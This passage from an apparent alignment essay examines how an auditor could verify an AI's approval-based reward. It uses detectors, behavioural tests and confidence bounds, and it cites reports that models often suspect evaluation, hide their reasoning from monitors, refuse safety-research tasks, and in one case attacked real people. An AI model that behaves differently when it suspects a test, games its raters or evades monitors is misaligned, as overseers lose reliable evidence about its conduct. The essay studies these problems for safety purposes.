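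She can get some warning by keeping a frozen copy of the detector and running it alongside the updated one on fresh scenes. If they start to give different results, either the labels or the AI's concepts have changed, and she can suspend the reward while she finds out which. The comparison won't help if both copies make the same mistakes. A detector is easier to trust as an alarm than as a source of reward, because the AI has less reason to search for the detector's mistakes when its reward doesn't depend on them.

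### Testing what the AI does

The remaining fallback is to test the AI's behavior without examining its internal representations. The auditor puts the AI in situations where different senses of approval call for different actions, and records what it does. In one case, a softened report would get a warm reply and a high rating from Ana, while an accurate one would annoy her but pass her checks. In another, the AI could tamper with the rating form. These tests work on any kind of AI, including one whose activations nobody can interpret, and they measure behavior, which is what people ultimately care about.

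These checks reveal less about why the AI behaves as it does. An AI may report bad news because it values Ana's considered verdict, or because it expects her to catch it if it lies. An AI with either motive will behave the same way as long as she might catch a lie.

Byrnes has worried about this in his own proposal. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A much more capable AI could come up with lies so hard to discover that it might never imagine being found out. He counters that approval also gives people pride in their virtues, which can work without an audience. But people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. He went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

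The auditor therefore needs cases in which the AI has good reason to think nobody will find out. These are hard to stage because the auditor is watching.

The fallbacks can be used together. Behavioural tests are worth running whatever the auditor finds inside the model, and a family of representations can help her work out why a test went badly. Tying the reward to a detector is the riskiest of the three, because training then rewards the AI for exploiting the detector's errors.

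### How much a clean record supports

Suppose the AI passes every behavioural test. If its true error rate is $p$ and the $n$ cases are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 300 cases the bound is 0.99%, so seeing no failures supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. An AI that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 cases.

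That figure is how often the test would pass an AI that fails 1% of the time, not the probability that this particular AI is unsafe. If the builders test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets a clean record rises to about 63%.

Only discriminating cases, where Ana's feelings and expressions differ, count towards $n$. If the two agree in 950 of 1,000 cases, the other 50 support a bound of about 6%, not the 0.3% suggested by all 1,000. Near-copies don't count in full. If the auditor makes 300 cases by changing the names in 30 stories, and the AI treats all ten versions of a story alike, she has 30 independent cases and a bound of about 10%.

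If one of the 300 cases fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and she would need about 470 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%. She can't reuse the same 300 cases after fixing the fault, because the AI may have learned them.

A check also needs a rule for refusals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused some of the work. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had agreed. If an AI refuses 100 of the auditor's 300 cases and passes the rest, the bound on its failure rate is 1.5% for the cases it accepts.

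Even when tests support an error rate "below 1%", that bound holds only for the kind of case the auditor tested. If one case in ten after release is of a new kind, on which the AI might always fail, the overall bound rises to about 11%. An AI that can steer people into new situations may choose that proportion itself. Even a 1% error rate means 10,000 errors over a million discriminating cases. To support a claim of less than one error in a million, the auditor would need about three million cases without an error.

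### When the AI suspects a test

The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, gave a reason to doubt this. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several changes that make recent models harder to oversee. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

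If the auditor's 300 cases went the same way, the AI would have considered the possibility of a test in 288 of them. The other 12 support an upper bound of only 22% on how often it fails when it isn't thinking about tests. An AI that failed 10% of the time in that situation, and never otherwise, would have a 28% chance of passing all 300 cases, and it would be certain to pass if it suspected a test every time.

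This is close to the worst case, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to get closer to measuring an effect on behaviour by having a judge look for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the same share applied to the auditor's cases, 171 would remain, for a bound of about 1.8%. But those 171 might be the easy ones, if the AI is most suspicious when the temptation is greatest. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, we can't tell which bound to use.

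A model's written reasoning may not be enough to identify the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the models tested earlier. Such a model could also notice a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

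More realistic tests help somewhat. For its work on sabotage, AISI built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models in this simulation were substantially less likely than models in Petri to consider that they might be in a test. AISI also ran tasks from its real use of a coding assistant through the simulation, which lets it separate models' suspicion about the task from their suspicion about the setting. An auditor could likewise replace invented stories about Ana with work real customers have requested.

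A failure still counts as evidence when the AI suspects it is being tested. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

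A brain-like AI might be especially alert to tests. Approval Reward depends on what other people think about the AI, so an AI that has it would learn to notice who is watching it, and an auditor watches it closely.

### The strongest claim for each result

Every claim in the table applies to one version of the AI and one sense of approval, here felt approval, within the range of cases the auditor tested. The internal results also hold only if she has ruled out effects of her tools.

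| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Auditors find an aim that researchers planted | The method can find aims of that kind with that much access |
| A probe detects felt approval in new stories where people hide their feelings | The activations contain information about felt approval |
| Changing the direction also changes what the model predicts about Ana, and little else | The model can use this representation to predict her |
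| One representation meets all five conditions | The model has a crisp concept of felt approval, which the auditor can compare with the reward |
| Several representations pass, together with tests of how they combine | The family tracks felt approval, though the model may use something outside it |
| A trained detector agrees with reliable labels where the senses separate | The detector works as a monitor until the AI's concepts or circumstances change |
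| No failures in 300 independent discriminating cases, with good evidence that suspicion of a test makes no difference | The error rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence |
| The same record, but the AI often suspects a test | The error rate is below 1% under test conditions |
| No search finds a stable representation | These tools found no concept to verify against, though one may exist |
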